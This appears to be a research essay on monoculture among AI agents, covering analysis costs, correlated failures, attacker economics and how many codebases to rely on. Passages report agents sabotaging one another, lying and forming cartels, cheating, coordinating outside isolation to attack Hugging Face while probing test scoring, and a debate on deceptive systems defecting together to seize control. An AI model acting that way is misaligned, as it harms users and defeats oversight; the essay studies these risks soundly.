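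In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, reaches a conclusion closer to Shulman's. Wei Dai observes that companies stop growing when the cost of coordinating people outweighs the savings from size. Much of that cost comes from differences in values: employees pursue their own interests, managers have to monitor and audit them, and each side knows things the other doesn't. If every worker were a copy of one AI system loyal to the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear, and companies could grow much larger. A country might even put its whole economy under copies of one system to outcompete others.

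Checking is only one of the costs on this list, but copies reduce it as the trust game suggests, since one audit would cover the entire workforce. The argument depends on all the copies serving the same person, because Anthropic's identical instances sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted. A firm that fills every post with copies would still have to give them compatible orders, and one that hires copies from outside would have to consider whose orders they follow. Hanson notes that agents can coordinate poorly even when their values match perfectly.

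### When everyone picks the same algorithm

None of this shows whether a uniform population would be good for the users whose choices create it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study firms that can rank job applicants with a shared algorithm or judge them separately. They show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens. The usual worry is that it will fail everywhere at once when conditions suddenly change.

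An invented example shows how. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad. They choose in random order, and each takes the available applicant it ranks highest. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%, and the two recruiters make mistakes independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, ranking the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 40% and last 50%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the bad applicant.

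| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 24% | 25.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each hires the bad applicant 25% of the time, compared with 24% if both had kept their recruiters. The firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, which is the bad applicant 40% of the time, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the applicants independently.

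The damage in this example is small, and two papers from April 2026 suggest that this may be typical. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms can choose rationally whether to adopt a shared algorithm, having the option can reduce welfare only modestly. It responds to earlier work by Peng and Garg, which suggested that a shared algorithm can be arbitrarily worse than separate ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. It leaves open how large the loss can be in several other models.

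Firms can also share an algorithm that combines independent judgements. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes an "ensemble", in which all firms use the average of the estimates that separate algorithms would produce. As the number of algorithms in the average grows, the probability that the firms hire only the best candidates approaches 1.

For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be several independent analyses of one popular codebase. At the price in the trust game, ten analyses of a codebase with 10,000 copies would cost 0.7 per copy, a tenth of the per-copy cost of one analysis of a codebase with 100 copies. A uniform population could therefore be checked much more thoroughly at a lower cost per copy.

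### Making rare code as easy to trust as common code

Rare codebases are at a disadvantage because few users share the work of analysing them. The disadvantage shrinks if a reader can easily establish how a program behaves, however many others run it. For example, DupocBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so its decision doesn't depend on how many users the opponent's program has.

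Even DupocBot favours some programs over others, because it recognises only cooperation that has a short enough proof. Duclaux and colleagues' example is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except a program called CupodBot. When it meets DupocBot, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none and cooperates. To predict this, DupocBot has to prove that the search will fail, and its proof can't be longer than the proofs that CupodTrollBot is searching for. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an open problem in mathematical logic, so DupocBot may defect against a program that would have cooperated. Programs that read code this way favour opponents whose code is easy to prove things about, regardless of how common that code is.

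Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997, moves the work of finding the proof to the supplier:

1. The user publishes a rule, for example that no payment may leave an account without the owner's approval.
2. The maker writes a program and a formal proof that the program obeys the rule.
3. The maker sends the program and the proof together.
4. A small checking program on the user's machine confirms that the proof is valid and that it applies to this program.
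5. The user runs the program only if it passes.

The user doesn't have to trust the maker or know how many other people run the program. If someone changes the program before it reaches the user, either the proof no longer fits or the changed program still obeys the rule.

A rare codebase can survive with a much smaller share of the population when its maker pays for the proof. If the proof costs 700 and the maker earns 25 per dealing, the maker recovers the cost after 28 dealings across all its customers. Suppose 1,000 users have 100 dealings each. When every user pays for its own analyses, a codebase needs 35% of the population to survive. When the maker pays, the codebase needs 28 dealings out of 100,000, or 0.028%. Large makers still have the ordinary advantage of spreading the cost of the proof over more sales, but a small maker no longer has to be popular before anybody will look at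 its code.

Models of simulation usually leave this possibility out. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, for example, assume that neither player controls the cost of simulation.

Duclaux and colleagues illustrate how much less work it can take to check formal mathematics than to write it. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines behind their results in about two months. To judge whether the theorems mean what they seem to mean, a reader can concentrate on ten definitions, because a checking program verifies the rest. The reader still has to trust that program and an existing library of logic.

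Proof-carrying code works only for rules about ordinary software, so rare codebases are still at a disadvantage in verdicts about how a large neural network behaves.

### What selection favours when agents can read each other

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated how a population of programs changes over time. The eight programs included DupocBot, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and TitForTatBot, which simulates how its opponent treats the unconditional cooperator and makes the same move. The programs met at random in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each program 2 points and mutual defection gave 0. If only one defected, it gained 3 and the other lost 1. Each program's share of the population then grew or shrank according to the replicator equation.

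The researchers started from 1,000 random populations, and all of them ended in full cooperation, though rarely with a single program:

| Programs left at the end | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot only | 8 |
| Unconditional cooperator and DupocBot | 7 |

Selection made the populations uniform in behaviour but not in code. The three surviving programs all cooperate with one another, so each earns 2 whatever its share, and the most common one has no advantage. DupocBot survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It was also the only one of the three that no program in the set could invade, because defectors exploit a population of unconditional cooperators and another program in the set exploits TitForTatBot.

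The set didn't include an exact-match program, which would have produced a very different result. Suppose two versions of CliqueBot that differ by one character have shares of 60% and 40%. With the same payoffs, each earns 2 when it meets its own version and nothing otherwise, so the larger earns 1.2 per dealing and the smaller 0.8. The larger version then grows until the other disappears. The push toward one codebase is therefore strong when readers recognise trustworthy programs by comparing text, and almost absent when they can prove behaviour without any effort.

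A rare program can still struggle in a population of proof-based readers. When Duclaux and colleagues added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against DupocBot, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. In a population of almost all defectors, a few copies of DupocBot earn something only when they meet one another, so they spread extremely slowly. The newcomer in the trust game faces the same problem, although in the simulation reading does not reduce a program's payoff.

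In the researchers' experiments with partial signals, programs that required 80% certainty before cooperating needed signals that removed 48% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity if the signals came from its behaviour, or 57% if they came from its text. For 90% certainty, the figures were 66% and 79%. At or above these levels, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, and below them nearly all ended in mutual defection. Text was the more efficient signal when programs required less certainty, but behaviour worked better when they required more, which again weakens the case for identical code. These thresholds depend on an assumption about the open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

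*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short texts in plain English. One player, the dictator, sees the other player's strategy and then either splits a sum of money equally or keeps all of it. A language model reads both texts and works out what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

A strategy that shares exactly when the other player would share with it scored highest, at 59.06. A strategy that refuses to share with defectors or with players who are generous to defectors came second with 59.01. Always sharing scored 48.08, and always taking came last with 40.43.

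Glass then let successful strategies become more common. With strong selection, about 80% of random starting populations moved toward an even three-way split between the top two strategies and another conditional cooperator. The rest moved toward a mixture of five strategies, including the unconditionally generous one and one that punishes anybody who exploits it. The starting shares of two rival strategies alone predicted the outcome 91% of the time. The population can therefore tip toward one set of norms, but several different texts share those norms.

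The second outcome disappeared once about 11% of the strategies' authors cared about the total payoff of all players and the rest cared only about their own payoff. Every starting population then moved toward the first mixture. Mixed aims among the authors thus made the result more predictable, while several strategies continued to coexist.

Having a language model read an agent's description takes little work, and the model can handle rewording that would defeat an exact-match program. Two other models agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. But these descriptions were short, and the game made agents follow them exactly. A real agent's description might be false, and checking it would again take a lot of work.

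In an earlier tournament, held in 2013, a group of online enthusiasts submitted programs that could read each other's source code. According to Glass, the analysis worked so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Reading code carries no penalty in either of the 2026 experiments, which helps to explain why several programs coexist. If each reading slightly reduced DupocBot's payoff, the unconditional cooperator would earn slightly more than DupocBot, which would lose ground until defectors could return. If readers instead lost payoff only the first time they read a codebase and could reuse the verdict, more common opponents would reduce their payoff less per match. If readers then favoured those opponents, the tie between the surviving programs would break in favour of the most common one. The experiments show that transparency doesn't by itself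 lead to identical code, but they can't show how much a penalty for reading would change this.

### Other reasons for uniformity

Even if checking cost nothing, most agents might still run on a few models. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as they like. Training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while a running instance needs only a few dozen.

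In Epoch AI's formula for this, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power that runs the model, T is the computing power that trained it, and c is probably around 1, with substantial uncertainty. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies are at work. If T also doubles, each copy becomes more productive, and output rises fourfold in total when c = 1. The formula holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and it leaves out the effect of rising output on prices.

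Suppose two developers each have half of the available computing power and train separate models. By this formula, each produces a quarter of what one developer with all the computing power could produce, so together they produce half. For comparison, the trust game gives the user's gain per dealing when one codebase serves everybody and when two share the population equally:

| | One codebase | Two codebases |
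|---|---|---|
| Output, by the training formula (c = 1) | 100% | 50% |
| User's gain per dealing, M = 100 | 16.25 | 7.5 |
| User's gain per dealing, M = 10,000 | 24.91 | 24.83 |

For users with few dealings, the cost of analysis could push toward uniformity about as strongly as the cost of training, but it hardly matters next to the cost of training for users with many dealings. The comparison is rough because the first row measures what developers produce, while the other rows measure what users gain.

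The market for agents can add to the pressure toward uniformity. A company that already supplies a firm's email and accounting software can include its own agent, and employees may use it because it is there. Wei Dai mentions fixed costs and network effects among the existing advantages of large companies. Buyers may also choose a well-known agent because nobody will blame them if something goes wrong.

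Counting the models that deployed agents run on would not separate these causes, because each leads to a small number of models. Epoch AI's argument is theoretical and gives no such count. None of the studies above isolates the effect of analysis costs on a population. Kovařík and colleagues vary the cost of simulation, but only for a single agent. Duclaux and colleagues and Glass study whole populations, but let agents read each other at no cost. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms adopt the shared algorithm because it ranks applicants better, and nobody has to check it. The trust game estimates therefore show how large the effect could be under stated assumptions, but are not evidence that it has shaped any real market.

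Several observations could help distinguish analysis costs from other causes of uniformity. Training costs give developers a reason to share a model but not instructions or tools, so if instructions and tools also converge, analysis costs are a more likely explanation. Analysis costs should also lead users with few dealings to concentrate on fewer codebases than users with many. And if analysis becomes much cheaper while training doesn't, the number of codebases users are willing to trust should rise roughly in proportion to the drop in cost.

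## Measuring the risk that copies fail together

If most agents run the same codebase, any flaw the analysts missed is present in most agents. Whether those agents fail at the same time also depends on whether their inputs are related. Suppose a flaw makes a money-managing agent lose its user's $100,000 on 0.3% of inputs, which is rare enough that 1,000 random tests can miss it. If 10,000 copies each handle a different, unrelated input, about 30 of them fail, and the users lose $3 million in total. If all 10,000 copies act on the same news report, the average loss is still $3 million, but it comes from a 0.3% chance that the report triggers the flaw in every copy and the users lose $1 billion at once.

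### How one failure becomes many

Copies can fail together when the same event reaches all of them and triggers a flaw they share. An attacker can also find an input that works on one copy and send it to the rest. One copy's failure can spread to others through messages, shared files or imitation, even without a common trigger.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, draw similar distinctions for organisations that run several AI agents. In "monoculture collapse", agents on similar models share a weakness to the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. In "cascading reliability failures", one agent's mistakes spread through the network. They assume that one organisation controls all the agents and do not consider hostile outsiders.

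An operator may also be unable to tell a joint failure from genuine agreement, according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness*, because every agent reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none raises an alarm. Asking ten copies the same question is therefore a weak way to detect a flaw they all share.

### Attackers spread their costs too

Suppose an attacker spends $700,000, the price of the analysis in the trust game, to find an input that makes every copy of a codebase hand over $100. With n copies in use, the attacker's profit is $100n − $700,000, so the attack is profitable above 7,000 copies. The figures are illustrative, but the attacker's one-time cost is spread over all the copies, just as the cost of the analysis is.

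| Copies in use | Cost of analysis per copy | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $700 | −$600,000 |
| 7,000 | $100 | 0 |
| 10,000 | $70 | $300,000 |
| 100,000 | $7 | $9.3 million |

Growth from 10,000 copies to 100,000 saves users $63 per copy and multiplies the attacker's profit by 31. Rarity gives some protection, since a codebase with 1,000 copies isn't worth attacking at this price, however bad its flaws are. But at the trust game's stakes of $100,000 per copy, seven copies are enough to cover the attacker's costs.

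An attacker's payoff depends on how many copies it can reach before somebody notices and fixes the flaw. An attack that hits 500 copies a day needs two weeks to break even. Frequent updates, which make verification verdicts out of date, can also stop exploits from working.

Finding flaws may become much cheaper. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Without human help, the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. At that cost, an attacker who could take $100 from each copy would need only two copies to make a profit. But the systems were searching ordinary code, which differs from tricking an AI agent out of money, and the same tools would also make analysis cheaper.

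If the 10,000 copies are split evenly between two codebases, an exploit for one codebase reaches 5,000 copies and brings in $500,000, less than the exploit cost. If the exploit has a 40% chance of also working on the other codebase, the expected income rises to $700,000 and the attacker breaks even. The protection from a second codebase therefore depends on how often both have the same weakness.

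### Estimating the common-cause share

The common-cause share, β, is the fraction of one codebase's failures that strike the other codebases at the same time. At β = 0, two codebases fail together only by coincidence. At β = 1, the second fails whenever the first does, and having both is no safer than having one. To estimate β for two codebases that fail equally often, an analyst can proceed as follows:

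1. Run both on the same situations, drawn in the same way as real use.
2. Record the rate p at which each one fails and the rate q at which both fail.
3. Subtract the joint failures that coincidence would produce, p².
4. Calculate β = (q − p²) / (p − p²).

Suppose each codebase fails in 200 of 10,000 situations, and both fail in 80. If the failures were independent, both would fail in about 4, so β = (80 − 4) / (200 − 4), or about 39%.

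If one codebase fails more often than the other, β depends on which one's failures it is calculated from. All of a strong codebase's few failures may also occur in a weak one, even though most of the weak one's failures do not occur in the strong one. A user should therefore calculate β from the failures of the codebase they rely on most.

The estimate needs about 100 failures of one codebase to be accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. If the codebase fails on 0.3% of inputs, collecting that many failures takes about 33,000 test cases. This may be why researchers mostly study errors that are easier to collect, such as wrong answers to exam questions.

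Two codebases can have a β above zero without sharing any code or training. In a model from Eckhardt and Lee, which Ghanem adapts to AI, some situations are hard for every codebase. Suppose 10% of situations are hard, each codebase fails in 20% of those independently of the other, and neither fails elsewhere. Each then fails 2% of the time overall. Both fail in 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.4% of situations, ten times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent across all situations, and β is about 18%.

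Ghanem focuses mainly on AI models that check the work of similar models. He proposes measuring how often a checker misses the builder's own flaws and dividing this by how often it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio above 1 means the two share blind spots. An AI auditor that misses 10% of independently planted flaws would seem good enough for the trust game, where the limit was one in six. But if the maker wrote the agent with a similar model and the ratio is 2, the auditor misses 20% of the agent's real flaws, which exceeds the limit. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that AI builders, defenders and testers from one source fail together, which he says nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

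### Programs written separately, with the same mistake

Engineers once hoped to prevent joint failures by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. They had 27 programmers at two universities work separately, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

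Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents:

1. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal, 69 in all.
2. They kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random test cases.
3. They ran these on the same million random cases and compared the results with a reference program.

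Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a much smaller circle can contain them if they lie almost in a line. Arithmetic on the published counts suggests that about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 cases. All of them had passed the 200-case screening, which had only about an 8% chance of exposing the mistake.

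Someone who relied on one of these 18 versions and added another at random would have a 17 in 47 (36%) chance of picking one with the same flaw. The average β of 36% therefore averages over two very different outcomes, in which the second version shares either all 419 failures or almost none. Labels didn't help much to predict which outcome would occur. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of versions that failed on exactly the same cases, and in 87 of these pairs the two versions came from different coding tools.

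They also had every possible group of three versions decide by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the method, but much of the gain comes from outvoting the one very bad version. Without it, the average single version would have failed about 173 times, not far above the groups' 131. Voting also did not help a group in which two members had the circle mistake. The experiment covers a single programming task, so other tasks may give quite different results.

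### Language models with the same wrong answers

Exam questions allow comparisons of far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

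Some models with different names were almost indistinguishable. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so anyone who bought both for a second opinion would have gained almost nothing. The researchers know of no public statement that connects the two models.

Kim and colleagues also found that when a model grades other models' answers, it overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marks an error as correct if it makes the same error. An AI auditor with this bias would tend to pass flawed agents that resemble it.

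In their hiring simulation, each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had judged independently, this would have happened to about 0.3% (0.75²⁰).

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025), which compared 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, gives less worrying evidence. The models resembled one another but rarely all rejected the same person. These results are only loosely comparable with the hiring simulation, because the simulated firms all had the same vacancy and rejected three quarters of applicants. Changing the prompt also made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. Owners who write their own instructions may therefore make their copies a little more independent without changing the model, but someone then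 has to test the new instructions.

Excess agreement also depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, using a method from psychological testing that estimates a difficulty for each question as well as an ability for each model. After allowing for difficulty, the excess agreement was much smaller, and for some pairs of models it was slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity could therefore come from some questions being easier than others.

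But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because the method attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The correlation returned as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement while treating the models as independent.

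The right baseline depends on the decision. A user who loses money whenever two agents fail together should count every joint failure, whether it comes from a hard situation or from similar training, as the β calculated above does. A user choosing between possible second codebases needs to measure the joint failure beyond what difficulty explains, because no choice will help much in situations where every model fails.

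Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that other research found between human forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because even two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors whichever way it lands. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after the launch of ChatGPT, and found none beyond what new information explained. The test covered only 179 questions,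 so it would probably have missed a small effect.

### Provider, capability and training

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing two companies gives a buyer two codebases that fail independently. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one, but they found no clear effect when models rated CVs. In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

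*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found the same for trading decisions. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more similar trades, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a simple regression tends to make the results look more certain than they are. With only seven models, the study could also have missed a modest provider effect.

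Ross and colleagues show why this correlation matters for large groups. If N agents' leftover trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second fixed. For the seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the fixed part was 0.010, so adding any number of such agents would remove at most about half the variance.

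Shared training data may matter more than a shared base model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested earlier machine-learning systems and found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. The effect of sharing a base model depended heavily on how developers had adapted it. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors typically overlap in their training data, so changing vendors leaves this common source of errors in place.

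Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict joint errors from ordinary text. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better a compression program does on two models' answers together than separately. Text with shared patterns compresses better together. They then tested the models on ten other benchmarks and calculated, for each pair, how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for chance, using the pair's error rates and the answers of the other 36 models.

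The pairs whose text had the least in common scored 0.086 on this corrected measure, where 0 means chance, and the pairs with the most in common scored 0.167. The link had the same direction on all ten benchmarks after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. It was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Still, a buyer could run this kind of comparison without access to the models' weights or examples of failure.

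None of these studies measured β for agents that handle money, but together they give a rough idea of its size:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result | As an estimate of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | Failures on the same test case | 36%, by the arithmetic above | One task, and pairs shared all or almost nothing |
| Ross and colleagues | Trades beyond the response to price | Correlation of about 0.5 | Unclear, since similar trades need not be mistakes |
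| Spiro | Forecasting errors | Correlation of 0.77 | Probably too high, since uncertain outcomes affect all forecasts |
| Tieman and Markou | The same wrong answer | 0.09 to 0.17 above chance | Probably too low, since two different wrong answers don't count |

A user without measurements of its own should therefore not assume that β is close to zero, even for models from different companies.

### The same information, the same action

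Copies can also do harm together even when none of them is flawed. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the asset's true value jumped twice over 100 rounds. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one AI model. The more copies there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the copies all noticed when the two differed and traded to close the gap.

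The researchers then gave every copy the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. As the share of copies rose, the price moved further from the true value. When the market contained only copies, the average gap was five to seven times the baseline. Every order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments 42% to 68% of orders did, depending on the model. An attacker in this market doesn't have to break into any agent, because one false story that all of them read has the same effect.

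Some tasks require copies to act differently, for example to search different places or avoid selling at the same moment. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 models and 301 people could do this. They asked each participant to name something, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In one version any answer would do, in another participants earned a reward for matching a partner, and in a third they earned one for differing. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

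| | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer will do | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the task, as their written reasoning often mentioned that an obscure answer would be better, but copies tend to think of the same obscure answer. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time when it should have given a different one. A model with no randomness in its answers would match an identically instructed copy every time.

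Asking a model to write a long list of answers and pick one at random improved the results. A setting that makes the model's choice of words more random also improved them, but it made copies worse at matching. Telling models that they faced an identical copy had little effect on average. An owner may make it easier for copies to differ by giving each one a different number or role from the start.

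### What the Hugging Face incident adds

The cases so far involve agents that make the same choice separately, but agents can also communicate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

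About 58% of the agents took part. If they all ran one codebase, this was a large joint failure, but 500 agents stayed out. Only some agents failed in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment too, where 14% of the 100 Gemini agents cheated.

The incident doesn't provide an estimate of β, because β compares different codebases. It also can't show how much of the failure came from a tendency that all the agents had and how much from the messages they exchanged. Separating the two would require repeating the test with agents that really are isolated and counting how many attack. If the share were still around 58%, the messages would matter little, whereas a share of 1% would mean that a few attackers had drawn in nearly all the others. The agents were also in a hacking test, which makes attacks more likely than in ordinary work.

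### Would all copies defect, or none?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar, perhaps sharing almost all of their weights, so nearly all or nearly none of them would pursue the aims their makers intended. He was especially worried about deceptive systems, which behave well until it is safe for them to stop. If such systems share goals and can coordinate, they can all wait for the best moment and defect together, so people would get no early warning from a single system that tried too soon and failed.

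Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that one has to specify in what respect the systems are similar. He expected them to have similar algorithms but different fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for a particular job, and thought a system's aims would depend heavily on its fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters less once a system is general enough, because it then only directs the system to a task and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Shah did expect most systems to end up with similar aims, but because people would work to make them all safe.

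Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily, since humans are alike and still fight, and even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger accepted that agents serving different people would have such conflicting interests. But he thought the worst conflicts would arise between safe and unsafe systems, which would never exist at the same time if all systems were alike.

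The disagreement about warnings was harder to settle. Shah thought there would be no warnings at all only if what the systems can do together jumped suddenly. Hubinger said the systems would only need to be able to coordinate and wait. Another participant added that AI systems might learn to deceive, and to judge whether they would succeed, before they could seize control, so their first attempt would probably work. Shah asked why they wouldn't deceive people about smaller things first, for example by tricking a chief executive out of a company's money. Hubinger replied that he wouldn't count a deceptive model found in the laboratory as a warning, but Shah would, so they partly disagreed about what "warning" means.

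Evidence from 2026 supports several of Shah's points. Anthropic's identical agents sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted, and further training for business tasks made a Claude model lie and form cartels. At Hugging Face and in the DeepMind experiment, some agents joined in and others refused, and there were clear warnings in both cases. But Hubinger's claim is about systems with stable hidden goals, and nothing suggests that these agents had any. The 1,200 agents found a way to coordinate although their makers had tried to keep them apart, which makes one of Hubinger's assumptions more plausible.

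If Hubinger is right about such systems, estimates of β won't reveal the danger, because they are based on past failures and copies waiting for the right moment haven't failed yet.

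## Choosing how many codebases to rely on

A rough value for β, the share of one codebase's failures that strike other codebases at the same time, is enough to compare relying on one codebase with relying on several. The calculations below extend Kovařík and colleagues' trust game with simple arithmetic. Suppose a firm relies on 10,000 agents that manage $100,000 each. Analysing a codebase costs $700,000 and leaves a 1% chance of a missed flaw that will one day make every copy lose the money it manages.

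### One codebase or ten

If all the agents run one codebase, the firm has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The average loss is 100 failing copies, or $10 million. If the firm spreads the agents evenly over ten codebases, each with a 1% chance of a missed flaw, the average is still 100 copies (10 × 1% × 1,000), but the losses are smaller and more frequent. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one codebase fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 10^20.

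That last number is far too optimistic, because separate codebases often share causes of failure. A simple correction splits each codebase's 1% chance of failure into two parts. With probability β × 1%, a shared cause makes every codebase fail at once. With probability (1 − β) × 1%, a codebase fails for a reason of its own. At β = 0.3, the chance of total failure stays near 0.3%, however many codebases the firm adds.

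| Codebases | β | Average number of failing copies | Chance that some copies fail | Chance that all copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 100 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 10 | 0.3 | 100 | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

A shared cause may also affect only some codebases, as the circle mistake did in Ron and colleagues' experiment. Adding codebases would then help somewhat more than the table shows.

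### When a second codebase pays for itself

The average direct loss is $10 million with one codebase or two, so a second codebase is worth its cost only if a total failure does harm beyond the $1 billion in lost accounts. For example, the firm might go bankrupt or have no working agent left to make urgent payments. H denotes this extra harm.

1. With one codebase, the chance of total failure is p = 1%.
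2. With two, it is βp + ((1 − β)p)². The first term is the shared cause and the second is coincidence. At β = 0.3, this gives 0.3% + 0.0049% = 0.3049%.
3. The second codebase therefore lowers the chance of total failure by 0.6951 percentage points.
4. It is worth its $700,000 if 0.006951 × H is more than $700,000, so H must exceed about $101 million.

At β = 0.8, the chance falls by only 0.1996 percentage points, and H must exceed about $351 million. If we ignore the small coincidence term, the rule is H > C / (p(1 − β)), where C is the cost of the analysis and p is the chance of a missed flaw. Better analysis lowers p, which weakens the case for a second codebase. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, H would have to exceed about $1 billion at β = 0.3.

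A third codebase hardly changes the chance of total failure, and H would have to exceed about $14 billion to justify adding one. But the firm may go bankrupt well before all its agents fail. If losing half the accounts is enough to bankrupt it, then with two equal codebases the chance of bankruptcy is 1.7%, which is higher than the 1% with one codebase. With three, at least two would have to fail, and the chance drops to 0.31%. The firm therefore has to know what share of its agents it can lose without going bankrupt before it can choose the number of codebases.

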